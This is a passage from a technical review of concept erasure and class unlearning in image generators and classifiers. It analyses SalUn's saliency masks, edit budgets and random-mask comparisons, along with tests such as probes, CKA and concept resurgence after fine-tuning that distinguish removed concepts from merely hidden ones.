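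| All cross-attention | 5% | 21.5% (27.13) | 8.4% (26.43) | 11.0% (27.02) |
| Whole network | 100% | 2.0% (19.81) | 0.1% (19.91) | 0.1% (19.65) |

Li and colleagues do not say whether sparsity means the share of weights that stay frozen or the share that may change. They take the idea from dynamic sparse training, a way of training networks in which most weights are zero, where sparsity normally means the share of zeros. By analogy, sparsity here would mean the frozen share, so a setting of 20% would be an edit budget of 80%. In cross-attention, that budget would have left 21.5% of the pictures recognisable, compared with 8.4% at a budget of 50% and 11.0% at 20%. Raising the budget from 50% to 80% would therefore have made the erasure worse, which is the opposite of what the budget explanation predicts.

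On the other reading, the budgets are the same as the settings, and the smallest budget left 21.5%, which would support the explanation. This reading also fits the results better in one respect, because the 20% setting gave the weakest erasure in all three groups, and Fan and colleagues found that small budgets lead to weak erasure. But the paper's wording favours the first reading, so the direction remains unsettled.

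The middle column avoids the problem, since a setting of 50% means a budget of 50% either way. The budgets in that column are about 1%, 2.6% and 50% of the whole denoising network. Recognition falls as the budget rises, from 20.9% to 8.4% and then to 0.1%. We would expect this if the number of editable weights limited the erasure. But the three groups also differ in what their weights do. The keys and values can change only how the network uses the prompt, whereas the rest of the network also controls how it generates the image.

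Editing the whole network erased the classes almost perfectly, but its low CLIP score suggests that it also ruined the model. Li and colleagues also ran the version of ESD that edits weights outside cross-attention. It too erased all ten classes, but it produced only meaningless noisy backgrounds, with a CLIP score of 22.52. Some drop in the score is probably unavoidable if the prompts name the erased classes, but the whole-network edits scored even lower than this noise, at just under 20. Allowing more weights to change erased more but did much more damage, as it did in SalUn's own sweep.

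The best usable result came from a budget of 50% in cross-attention, or about 22 million editable weights at any one time. The classifier could then no longer recognise nine out of ten pictures of ten different classes. A mask that covers only a few per cent of a network can therefore be enough to erase most of ten concepts, at least with a suitable loss.

### A mask that changes during training

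In that test, however, the total number of changed weights was larger than the budget suggests. Li and colleagues' method regularly removes some weights from the mask and adds others whose accumulated gradients have become large. At step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps, it replaces the fraction

$$\tau(t)=\frac{r}{2}\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big)$$

of the mask, where $r$ is the fraction at the start. The replacements become fewer as training goes on. A weight that leaves the mask stops moving but keeps the change it has already made, so by the end of the run more than half of the weights may differ from their original values.

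With a fixed mask, the classifier still recognised 19.4% of the pictures after three classes were erased and 17.5% after ten. With a changing mask, it recognised 9.3% after three and 8.4% after ten. The changing mask may have worked better because it let more weights change in total or because it followed the gradients as they shifted.

Li and colleagues also varied how often the mask changed. Changing it every 400 steps left 12.5% of the pictures recognisable, every 200 steps 9.5%, every 100 steps 8.4%, and every 50 steps 12.0%. More frequent changes helped only up to a point. If only the total number of edited weights mattered, they should have kept helping, provided that each change replaced a similar fraction of the mask. However, these appear to be single runs, so differences of this size could be chance.

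The fixed-mask results are more informative about the effect of the number of concepts. With the same budget of editable weights, erasing ten classes left slightly less recognisable (17.5%) than erasing three (19.4%). A shortage of editable weights should have made the ten-class result clearly worse. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the three-class test used unusually difficult classes.

Li and colleagues reported separate class scores for the changing mask, so the same three classes can be compared across tests. On average, the classifier still recognised 9% of their pictures when only those three were erased, 26% when six classes were erased, and 16% when all ten were. The budget explanation fits the finding that the three classes were easiest to erase on their own, but not the finding that they were harder to erase alongside three other classes than alongside seven.

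### Budgets of 5% and less

*Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* cut the share of weights that SalUn could edit to 5% (reported as 95% sparsity) because image quality collapsed when SalUn could edit half of the weights in the single-pass generators. The collapse occurred even though each run erased only one CIFAR-10 class: automobiles, frogs or ships.

Even with 5%, SalUn still erased too little and did too much damage. The generators take no prompts, so the paper measures erasure by the fall in the number of pictures of the unwanted class. In the first of the two generators, this fall ranged from 43% for frogs to 91% for automobiles. The table gives averages over the three classes and uses the FID of the remaining classes to measure damage. Selective Amnesia, another unlearning method, had the same basic objective as SalUn in this test but let every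 weight change, with a penalty for moving weights that have high Fisher scores.

| Method | First generator: fall in unwanted pictures | FID | Second generator: fall in unwanted pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 4.6 | – | 8.0 |
| SalUn, 5% budget | 60.8% | 42.0 | 75.8% | 32.7 |
| Selective Amnesia, all weights | 72.5% | 51.6 | 80.5% | 41.5 |
| The paper's own method, no mask | 85.5% | 7.0 | 92.4% | 19.5 |

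Comparing SalUn with Selective Amnesia shows the usual trade-off, with more erasure and more damage when more weights can change. The comparison is loose because Selective Amnesia also has its penalty. The paper's own method, which has no mask, erased more and did less damage, so the number of editable weights alone cannot explain the damage. A more likely cause is the objective the paper used for SalUn and Selective Amnesia, which trains the generator to produce random noise in place of the unwanted class. The paper's own method instead moves those pictures towards the remaining classes.

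Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, reduced the budget to one layer. They worked mainly with CLIP itself and made it forget a person, so that it no longer matched pictures of Elon Musk, for example, with his name. Their method computes the forget and retain gradients once, at the original weights $\theta$. For each layer $l$ it then calculates two scores from the forget loss $L_f$ and the retain loss $L_r$:

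$$\mathrm{importance}(l)=\frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_l}L_f\|}{\|\theta_l\|},\qquad \mathrm{alignment}(l)=\cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_l}L_f,\nabla_{\theta_l}L_r\big).$$

A good layer to edit has high importance and low alignment. High importance means a small change has a large effect on the concept, and low alignment means the change has little effect on everything else. The method shortlists the layers that no other layer beats on both scores. It then moves a chosen layer's weights in a straight line along the layer's forget gradient, using ten rounds of binary search to find how far to move them.

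In a CLIP model with 151 million weights, the shortlisted layers that Cai and colleagues name each hold between about 0.2% and 1.6% of the weights. They compared the method with SalUn at two learning rates, measuring how often CLIP still identified the forgotten person, and its accuracy on ImageNet objects and on other celebrities:

| Method | Forgotten person | ImageNet objects | Other celebrities |
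|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 73.1% | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| SalUn, higher learning rate | 0.0% | 55.5% | 26.1% |
| SalUn, lower learning rate | 3.3% | 60.3% | 55.8% |
| One layer | 0.0% | 60.0% | 58.3% |

The single-layer method's lead over SalUn at the lower learning rate is small. The method also had an advantage in the test, because its binary search tries ten step sizes and checks each on 5% of the test set, while SalUn was tried with only two learning rates. But the comparison shows that changing less than 2% of a model's weights can be enough to make it stop recognising a person.

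Cai and colleagues also applied the method to Stable Diffusion. They changed one layer of the text encoder, the CLIP network that turns the prompt into numbers, and left the weights that generate the image unchanged. They report results on UnlearnCanvas comparable to those of existing methods. This kind of edit may only break the link between a concept's name and what the model can still draw, so changing a small number of weights may be enough to suppress a concept but not to remove it.

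The number of editable weights is also a poor measure of how much freedom an edit has. Once Cai and colleagues' method picks a layer, it may change hundreds of thousands of weights or more, but only in fixed proportion to one another, so a single number determines the whole edit. SalUn can change each of its editable weights separately and in a new direction at every step. If six concepts each needed a different direction, an edit along one straight line could not serve them all, even if it changed every weight in the network. Some other methods limit the rank of an edit, which restricts the number of directions in a similar way.

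## How to tell a removed concept from a hidden one

An erasure is incomplete if the concept still appears in ordinary outputs. It is superficial if the concept no longer appears there but someone can recover it from the network's internals or by light retraining. Cheng and colleagues also call SalUn's failure on six styles superficial, but by these definitions it was incomplete. More training may finish an incomplete erasure, but a superficial one has already met its training objective, so more of the same training may change nothing inside the network.

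### Output classifiers

The usual test for a generator is its unlearning accuracy (UA) on prompts that name the concept. An edited classifier is tested on photographs of the forgotten class. Its forget accuracy, the share of those photographs it still labels correctly, should be near zero.

This test covers only the prompts someone thought to try. *Unstable Unlearning* reports that some edited models, after further training, drew an erased object when asked for a different one, such as an erased car when asked for an aeroplane. This happened for fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts, but UA would have missed all of these cases.

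A classifier can also stop naming a class without losing it, as Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, show. A classifier turns an image $x$ into a list of features $h(x)$. Its last layer then gives each class $k$ the score $w_k\cdot h(x)$, and the highest score wins. In a well-trained network, the features of each class cluster around their mean $\mu_k$, and $w_k$ points in the same direction as $\mu_k$. If the features stay fixed, gradient ascent on class $k$ ends with

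$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k,\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

The class now gets a negative score on its own images and never wins, although the features are the same as before.

To check this, Gao and colleagues froze everything except the last layer and made a CIFAR-10 classifier forget three of its ten classes by gradient ascent with a retain term. Forget accuracy was 0%, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.7%, slightly better than when all the weights could change. In the reverse test, they tied each $w_k$ to $\mu_k$ so that the last layer could no longer become misaligned with the features. SalUn's forget accuracy on three classes then rose from 0% to 76%, which showed that its apparent success had depended heavily on the last layer.

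### Linear probes

A linear probe replaces the network's last layer. The tester freezes the other layers, runs labelled images from every class, including the forgotten one, through them, and trains a new last layer on the features they produce. The score is how often this new layer recognises unseen images of the forgotten class. When Gao and colleagues tracked random labelling during training, forget accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few steps, while the probe's accuracy hardly moved.

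A high probe score does not prove that the network has retained the class. A network trained without aeroplanes still learns features such as wings from birds and metal from cars, and these may be enough for a probe to identify aeroplanes. On CIFAR-10, networks retrained without one class scored 77% on that class with a probe, compared with 94% for the original network. On CIFAR-100, the retrained network scored 85% and the original only 75%. Probe scores therefore mean little without a retrained network for comparison, as do the other internal tests.

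The retrained reference also has to come from the same study. Habbati and colleagues used the same architecture and dataset as Gao and colleagues, but their retrained networks scored 91.8% with a probe, fourteen points higher. After SalUn the score was 98.0%, about six points above retraining, compared with fifteen in Gao and colleagues' study. Habbati and colleagues trained their original networks for 182 epochs and the retrained ones for only 40, so training length may explain part of the difference between the two.

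A probe finds only information that a linear layer can use, and only in the layer where the tester attaches it. Habbati and colleagues also ran a weaker version, head-only relearning, which retrains the last layer on only the retained classes and checks whether the forgotten class comes back. Nearly any network will pass, because retraining without the forgotten class's label gives the last layer no training signal to predict it.

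### Prototype recovery

Prototype recovery needs no training and very few examples. The tester averages the features of, say, five images of the forgotten class, then checks whether other images of that class lie closer to this average than to the averages of the other classes.

On CIFAR-10, Habbati and colleagues recovered 93.2% of the forgotten images from networks after SalUn, 41.5% from retrained networks and 25.5% from untrained ones. The gap between SalUn and retraining is far wider than with the probe. A probe can combine many weak clues, but prototype recovery works only if the class forms a compact cluster, and a network that never saw the class is unlikely to form one. The silhouette score, which measures this clustering by comparing the distances between images of the same class with their distances to other classes, was 0.62 after SalUn and −0.09 after retraining.

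The same test was misleading on CIFAR-100. Recovery fell from 67.9% in the original networks to 25.5% after SalUn, the same as in retrained networks, which suggests perfect erasure. But the probe still scored 92.5% after SalUn, compared with 87.4% after retraining. Unlearning had disturbed the cluster without making the class much harder to separate from the others.

### Layer-wise similarity

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the features of two networks on the same images. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the features from the two networks, with one row per image and the mean of each column subtracted. The matrix $K=XX^\top$ has one entry for each pair of images, which measures how alike they are to the first network, and $M=YY^\top$ does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two matrices:

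$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2}}.$$

A CKA of 1 means that the same images have similar representations in both networks, and 0 means that the two patterns of similarity are unrelated. Testers can compute CKA at every layer.

Habbati and colleagues compared each edited network with its original and found that most of the difference was in the last block, while the early and middle layers had barely changed. This comparison shows where the edit is, but the size of a change doesn't show whether the concept was removed, since erasure may need only a small change and a large one may be damage.

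Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used ten retrained networks as the reference instead, each trained from a different random start. This gives a range for how much two properly retrained networks differ by chance. On images of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, the range was 0.777 to 0.836. All seven unlearning methods in the test fell below it, including several with a forget accuracy of zero:

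| Network | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | CKA with retrained networks, forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 |
| Another retrained network | 0.0% | 98.7% | 0.800 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 0.0% | 97.4% | 0.603 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.517 |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 0.0% | 97.9% | 0.087 |
| UNSIR | 0.0% | 27.6% | 0.017 |

A low CKA shows that a network differs from a retrained one, but not that the concept is still there. Yong and colleagues treat it as a sign that forgetting is only apparent, but damage to the network lowers CKA just as leftover knowledge does. The original network, which can still recognize the class, scores higher than SCRUB, which trains the network to produce different outputs from the original on the forget set. UNSIR, which wrecked the network, scores lowest.

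Some of the mismatch with retraining is also in the classes the network was meant to keep. SCRUB moved the average features of the forgotten class in nearly the same direction as retraining did (cosine 0.93). For the retained classes, the cosine was −0.28, compared with 0.54 for another retrained network.

Yong and colleagues also prove that a network can match a retrained one on every output and still have different features. The simplest way to produce such a network is to double every feature and halve the last layer's weights. That difference is harmless, and it doesn't affect CKA because the scaling cancels. The theorem doesn't show that any particular mismatch in features matters.

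### Relearning from a few examples

Another test is how fast the network learns the concept again. Yong and colleagues trained each network on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until it recognised 90% of the test images. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached 90%, in 44 to 48 epochs. Networks edited with Selective Synaptic Dampening needed 25 to 35, and two of the three edited with POUR-D, which changes the features directly, needed only 15 or 16. Both kinds of edited network also kept more of their accuracy on other classes, so they had evidently retained something useful.

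The speed of recovery can be misleading on its own. SCRUB reached 90% on the forgotten class in four or five epochs, but its accuracy on the retained classes was then 0%, probably because it gave the forgotten label to almost everything. With Amnesiac unlearning, which relabels the forgotten images, the class did not recover in any of three runs. Its CKA was among the lowest, so a large mismatch with a retrained model does not necessarily mean that the class is easy to recover.

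### Recovery after unrelated training

The most practical test for generators is to train the edited model on pictures that don't show the erased concept, as someone adapting it for their own purposes would, and then measure UA again. Cheng and colleagues ran this test after erasing Abstractionism, using either a random selection of other UnlearnCanvas pictures or plain photographs. The table gives the full results.

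| Method | Further training on | UA before | After 2 epochs | After 4 | After 6 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Random selection | 89% | 11% | 8% | 7% | 13% |
| SDD | Random selection | 100% | 42% | 31% | 1% | 23% |
| MiM-MU | Random selection | 97% | 90% | 92% | 86% | 86% |
| SalUn | Plain photographs | 89% | 86% | 86% | 82% | 82% |
| SDD | Plain photographs | 100% | 78% | 87% | 84% | 90% |
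| MiM-MU | Plain photographs | 97% | 89% | 87% | 93% | 90% |

Like MiM-MU, SDD (Safe Self-Distillation) uses no retained data. Both methods copy a model's response to a blank prompt, but MiM-MU copies the original model, while SDD copies the model it is editing, which changes during training. SDD's erasure came undone and MiM-MU's mostly did not, so doing without retained data is not enough to make an erasure last.

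This comparison has no retrained model, so some of the recovery could be ordinary generalisation from the other styles. MiM-MU's result makes that less likely, because its model learned little of Abstractionism from the same pictures. The scores are also noisy, with SDD's rising from 1% to 23% in the last two epochs, and the test covers only one style.

*Unstable Unlearning* gives broader evidence of the effect, which it calls "concept resurgence". Its first test erased a hundred celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the model for 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. The second erased cars, ships and birds, then trained the model on pictures of unrelated things such as bees and lobsters. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the erased concepts.

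| Method | 100 celebrities, before | After | 3 objects, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| ScissorHands | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

EraseDiff's result on objects is a very clear case of superficial erasure. SalUn's is mostly incomplete erasure, since the three objects still appeared in 83% of the pictures before any further training. The spread across three random seeds was 53 points, though, so the outcome depended heavily on chance. SalUn also did better on a hundred celebrities than on three objects. A fixed limit on how much the weights can be edited would not easily explain this, but the two tests differ in many ways besides the number of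 concepts.

Erasing more concepts made resurgence worse only for ESD. For the other six methods, erasing up to a hundred celebrities or up to five objects made no clear difference. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, resurgence began within twenty training steps.

UCE still suppressed the faces when further training could change every weight, a harsher test than most of the other methods faced. This is useful to anyone who releases a model, but it does not show that the faces are gone. UCE leaves every weight outside cross-attention at its original value, so the faces may well be hidden in the model and hard to bring back by accident.

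A simplified model shows how pictures without the concept can restore it. *Unstable Unlearning* considers a linear diffusion model, which predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy picture $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$ by a matrix. Take a single direction in the space of pictures, along which the training pictures have variance $\lambda$ around zero. The weight with the lowest loss in that direction is

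$$w(\lambda)=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{\alpha\lambda+1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose erasure sets this weight to zero. Further training then moves it to $w(\lambda')$, where $\lambda'$ is the variance of the new pictures in this direction. If $\lambda'$ equals the variance of the old pictures, the weight returns to its original value, even though none of the new pictures shows the erased concept. If $\lambda'$ is zero, the model learns to remove anything in this direction as noise, and the concept does not return. This fits the results of Cheng and colleagues, where training on pictures in many styles brought Abstractionism back and training on pictures in a single style hardly did.

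*Unstable Unlearning* draws a stronger conclusion, that any overlap between the new training and the erased concept brings back some of the concept. Its proof does not establish this, because the lower bound contains an overlap factor that, as defined, is zero unless the erased concept takes up every possible direction.

*Erased but Recoverable* finds smaller effects with a milder kind of training. It erased guns, then used four pictures to teach the model to draw one particular dog. When this training used DreamBooth, a popular customisation method, guns appeared in 24% of the pictures from ESD's model, up from 2%. For UCE the share rose from 8% to 10%. Every figure is a multiple of 2%, which suggests fifty pictures per test, so UCE's rise may be a single picture.

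The paper attributes recovery to certain attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention layer. The outputs of some heads change little during customisation, and in edited models these heads are closer to the original model than others are. The paper's method therefore freezes the thirty most stable heads during erasure, so the edit has to change other parts of the network. After customisation with DreamBooth, guns appeared in 6% of pictures, compared with 34% when no heads were frozen. Freezing thirty random heads, or the thirty least stable, resulted in 4%, so on ordinary prompts freezing helped regardless of which heads were chosen. People can also recover some erased concepts with adversarial prompts, which they write to get around the edit, and freezing the most stable heads worked better against these.

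### Internal tests with many concepts erased

Habbati et al. and Yong et al. erased one class at a time. Gao et al. also applied probes to image classifiers after erasing several classes in one run: 3 of the 10 in CIFAR-10, 10 of the 100 in CIFAR-100 and 20 of the 200 in Tiny ImageNet. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes. NegGrad+ is gradient ascent with a retain term.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class | 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 class | 10 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 1 class | 20 classes |
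|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 60.8% | 66.1% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 67.3% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 46.4% | 30.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 73.9% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 58.0% | 54.7% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 78.2% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 89.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 55.6% | 56.5% |

With one class erased, NegGrad+ and SCRUB scored below the retrained network on both CIFAR datasets, so by this test they had removed at least as much as retraining would. With several classes erased, every method scored above the retrained network on all three datasets. The edited networks changed fairly little, but the retrained network's score fell because each extra class it never saw left it with fewer useful features. In CIFAR-100, the ten erased classes made up two complete groups of related classes, so the retrained network had not seen the classes most similar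 to them either. The same method can therefore look as thorough as retraining when it erases one class but clearly superficial when it erases ten.

The ordinary outputs in the same experiment help in assessing the two proposed causes of SalUn's failure with six styles. SalUn's forget accuracy was 0% for three classes, 0.1% for ten and 3.4% for twenty, so its mask did not stop it from suppressing twenty classes at once. Suppressing classes is easier than erasing styles from a generator, though, because changes to the last layer can produce most of the suppression. Another method, which removes the forgotten class's directions from the features without using gradients, did much worse with more classes. Its forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0% for one class and 57% for three. Erasing several concepts can evidently fail even when there are no gradients to cancel and no saliency mask limits the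 edit.

For diffusion models, the evidence on erasing many concepts comes from training the edited models further. No one appears to have published probes, prototype recovery or CKA for a diffusion model with many concepts erased, and none of the recovery tests above includes a generator retrained without the erased concepts. Training such a reference on UnlearnCanvas would take little compute, because the model learns the dataset's styles in a short, late round of training. Someone could tune Stable Diffusion on forty-four styles, leaving out the six that Cheng and colleagues erased, and run the same tests on it as on the edited models.

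## Does it matter which weights the mask selects?

Both proposed explanations for SalUn's failure on six styles assume that it matters which weights the mask selects. Cancellation in the mask is harmful only if it freezes weights that the erasure needs, and a shared budget is too small only if each style needs particular weights. Habbati and colleagues tested this assumption on single classes by replacing SalUn's mask with a random one, which worked just as well in their classifiers.

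### Saliency masks against random masks

The experiments used ResNet-18 networks, each made to forget one class. They covered ten classes from CIFAR-10 and ten from CIFAR-100, with three random seeds per class. For a given class, every run started from the same trained network and used the same loss, learning rate and ten epochs of training, so only the mask differed. SalUn's mask, a random mask and a Fisher mask each left half of the weights editable, and in a further set of runs every weight could change.

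Forget accuracy fell to 0% with SalUn's mask, with the random mask and with no mask. The networks' internal features were also similar. The table shows prototype recovery, the share of forgotten images that a tester can still identify by their closeness to five examples.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
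| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, every edit left the class almost as easy to recover as it was in the original network. The masks therefore suppressed the class equally well, but none removed it. A loss that did remove classes might still work better with one mask than with another.

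Habbati and colleagues reached a forget accuracy of 0% without a mask. In Fan and colleagues' test on whole CIFAR-10 classes, random labelling needed the mask to complete the last tenth of the erasure, so the shortfall without it may have come from the training settings.

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test cannot show that two masks work equally well, because it may simply have too little data to detect a difference. Habbati and colleagues therefore used a pair of one-sided tests. One tests whether SalUn's mask could be worse than the random mask by five percentage points or more, and the other whether it could be better by that much. If the data rule out both, the masks count as equivalent. This amounts to checking that the interval

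$$\bar d\pm 1.83\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{10}}$$

lies entirely between −5 and +5. Here $\bar d$ is the average difference over the ten classes, $s$ is the standard deviation of the ten differences, and 1.83 is the value that gives each test a 5% error rate. Habbati and colleagues chose the margin of five points in advance because repeated runs of the same method already differed by three or four.

On CIFAR-10, the mean difference in prototype recovery between SalUn's mask and the random mask was −0.6 points. The per-class scores give an interval from −1.7 to +0.5, which is well inside the margin. The linear probe, which trains a new last layer on the network's features, gave scores within 0.2 points of each other across all four conditions.

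Five points is a generous margin for the probe, though. On CIFAR-100, the probe's score was only about five points higher after SalUn than after retraining, so a mask that closed nearly all of that gap could have counted as equivalent to one that closed none of it. This hardly matters here, because the largest probe difference on CIFAR-100 was 0.6 points.

Prototype recovery is much less informative about the masks on CIFAR-100, mainly because the scores were very noisy. Without a mask, recovery of the class "pear" was 3.8%, 5.1% and 48.2% in three runs. Recovery with SalUn's mask was 12 points lower than with the random mask on bicycles and 11 points higher on dolphins. The interval for the average difference, from −5.8 to +3.5 points, is slightly too wide to establish equivalence and shows no clear difference either. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would need about forty classes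 to settle the question.

They also varied the edit budget from 10% to 70% on three classes from each dataset. SalUn's mask had no consistent advantage at any budget, although with so few classes they could have missed a modest advantage.

Two limits of the comparison matter more for the six-style problem. The equivalence tests measure what remains of the forgotten class, not the damage to other classes that Fan and colleagues introduced the mask to prevent. Training was also long for the task. On CIFAR-100, runs with SalUn's mask typically suppressed the class in one epoch and then trained for nine more. A random mask that worked more slowly at first would have had time to catch up, so the results don't show whether good selection helps when training is short.

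### A likely error in the labels

Habbati and colleagues recorded which wrong label each network most often gave to the forgotten images. On CIFAR-10, that label was the same with SalUn's mask, the random mask and no mask. The networks most often labelled aeroplanes as automobiles, automobiles as birds, birds as cats, and so on to trucks, which they labelled as aeroplanes. Habbati and colleagues attribute the agreement to the geometry of the features, in which each class moves to a neighbouring one.

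But this is the order of the labels in the dataset. On CIFAR-100, whose labels are in alphabetical order, SalUn's networks classified apples as aquarium fish, lions as lizards and tanks as telephones, each time choosing the next label in the list. Seven of the ten classes followed this pattern. The program almost certainly gave the forgotten images the next label, whereas the paper describes drawing a random wrong label for each image.

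The comparison between masks is still valid, since all the runs apparently used the same labels, but the loss probably differed slightly from SalUn's. Training a whole class towards one replacement pushes its images in a common direction, which may keep them together in the feature space and make them easier to recover. This may be one reason the probe scored higher after SalUn here than in Gao and colleagues' study, although the training differed in other ways too.

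### Gradient concentration

Habbati and colleagues attribute the equivalence to where the gradient is concentrated. Before applying any mask, they summed the squared entries of the forget loss's gradient in each part of the network. The last two of the network's four blocks and the final layer accounted for about 92% of the total on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100. In their account, every mask ends up editing the same late layers, so the choice of individual weights within them makes little difference.

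SalUn's mask puts 92% of its editable weights in the late layers, mainly because those layers hold about 94% of the network's weights. A random mask would put about 94% there. SalUn's mask leans a little towards the early layers, making 67% of the weights in the first block editable and 48% of those in the last. The gradient was also slightly less concentrated in the late layers than it would have been if spread evenly over all the weights.

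The gradient used for unlearning is more concentrated in the late layers than the gradient used to build the mask, with about 99% of its energy there on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100. The retain set's gradient has a similar distribution, at about 95% and 79%, so the pattern has little to do with forgetting. The measurement is also unstable. In three runs that started from the same trained network, the late layers' share of the forget gradient's energy for cats was 73%, 78% and 99.5%.

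A simpler explanation is that a large network offers many ways to make the same change, and a random half of its weights is enough for most of them. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, tested how well a trained network can learn a new task when only a random selection of its weights may change. An image network reached 98.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with either 1% or all of its weights trainable, and 97.8% with only 0.01% trainable.

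Smaller masks needed higher learning rates. The best rate was a hundred times higher for the 1% mask than for full training, and ten thousand times higher for the 0.01% mask. Xu and Zhang studied learning, whereas unlearning must also protect everything else the network has learned. Still, their result suggests another reason why Fan and colleagues' generator kept drawing aeroplanes with a 10% budget. Fan and colleagues appear to have used the same learning rate at every budget, and it may have been too low for that mask.

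### Masks for different classes

If each class depended on its own weights, SalUn's masks for different classes should have little in common. Habbati and colleagues compared them with the Jaccard index, $J$. For two masks that each cover half of the network, the share of all weights that appear in both is

$$s=\frac{J}{1+J}.$$

Two unrelated masks would share 25% of the network's weights, which gives an index of 0.333. On CIFAR-10, masks for different classes shared 28%, for an average index of 0.397. This means that 57% of the weights in one class's mask were also in another's, compared with 50% by chance. The index was almost the same on CIFAR-100, at 0.405. Class masks overlapped about as much with a mask built from the retain set, with an index of 0.395 on CIFAR-10 and 0.400 on CIFAR-100.

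The index of 0.397 suggests that the weights SalUn selects depend on the class it has to forget. Masks that selected the same weights for every class would have an index close to 1, and 0.397 is much closer to the value for unrelated masks. Habbati and colleagues instead take this result as evidence that the masks are barely specific to a class, and that SalUn would select largely the same weights whatever it had to forget. They also report that SalUn's masks overlap with random ones exactly as much as chance predicts, but this would be true of any mask.

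It is still unclear whether the masks differ because of the classes or just because of noise in the gradients. Comparing two masks built from different photographs of the same class would help show which. If their index were also about 0.4, SalUn's ranking would be mostly noise. The closest available figure is 0.674, for masks built from the same photographs with correct and with random labels. It shows that the masks depend heavily on the photographs.

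On either reading, the classes do not have separate pools of weights. SalUn's masks overlap slightly more than they would by chance. If the pools were separate, the masks would overlap less than chance, and two masks that each cover half of a network could share no weights at all. The ranking is also weak evidence of which weights a class needs, since a random mask omits half of the weights that SalUn ranks highest and still suppresses the class.

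### Erasing a class without the late layers

Habbati and colleagues then tested their explanation by freezing the last block and the final layer. This left only the earlier layers editable, about 25% of the weights. If forgetting depended on the late layers, it should have failed.

| Network | Forget accuracy | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-10 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-100 |
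|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 0% | 98.0% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Early layers only | 0–4% | 96.8% | 92.2% | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| Retrained | 0% | 91.8% | 87.4% | 41.5% | 25.5% |

In all sixty runs, the network still almost entirely stopped naming the class, and it kept about as much accuracy on the other classes as a retrained network. Erasure took two or three epochs on CIFAR-100 instead of one. Habbati and colleagues accept that the successful erasure refutes part of their account, because it shows that suppressing a class does not require editing the layers where most of the gradient lies.

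It also shows that a network can hide a class without any change to its last layer. Edits to the early layers change the features that reach the last layer, which mislabels images of that class as a result. A new last layer can still recognise those images.

The location of the edited weights made a large difference to prototype recovery on CIFAR-100. Editing only the early layers left 59.0% of the forgotten images recoverable, compared with 25.5% for SalUn's mask. Changes to the last block had evidently scattered the class's cluster, although the probe could separate the class equally well in both cases. Some of the difference might come from the smaller edit budget. Habbati and colleagues did not rule this out by repeating the test with a random mask of the same size. Tripling the learning rate barely changed recovery, so weak training is an unlikely cause.

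The frozen part also differed slightly from the "late" part in the gradient measurement. The 92% figure includes the third block, which stayed editable here and made up about three quarters of the editable weights. But that block holds only about 9% of the gradient energy on CIFAR-10, so the test still froze most of the region that the explanation relies on.

### What this implies for several concepts

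If the gradients of six concepts cancelled thoroughly enough, SalUn's mask would be no better than a random one. For erasing a single class from a ResNet-18, a random mask would do no measurable harm. In the idealised calculation for six unrelated concepts, SalUn's mask remains somewhat better than random.

The overlapping masks and the success of random ones also weaken the budget explanation somewhat, because neither suggests that each class needs its own weights. Six concepts could still need more editable weights than one, since a random mask that suppresses one class might fail to suppress several. Habbati and colleagues erased only one class per run. Gao and colleagues used SalUn to suppress twenty classes at once, but they did not compare its mask with a random one.

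Studies of language models raise a similar doubt about methods that locate the weights storing a piece of knowledge before editing. *LACUNA* (2026) reports that earlier studies found success did not depend on editing those weights. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) found that even an accurate location did not predict the best place to edit.

### Random masks in an image generator

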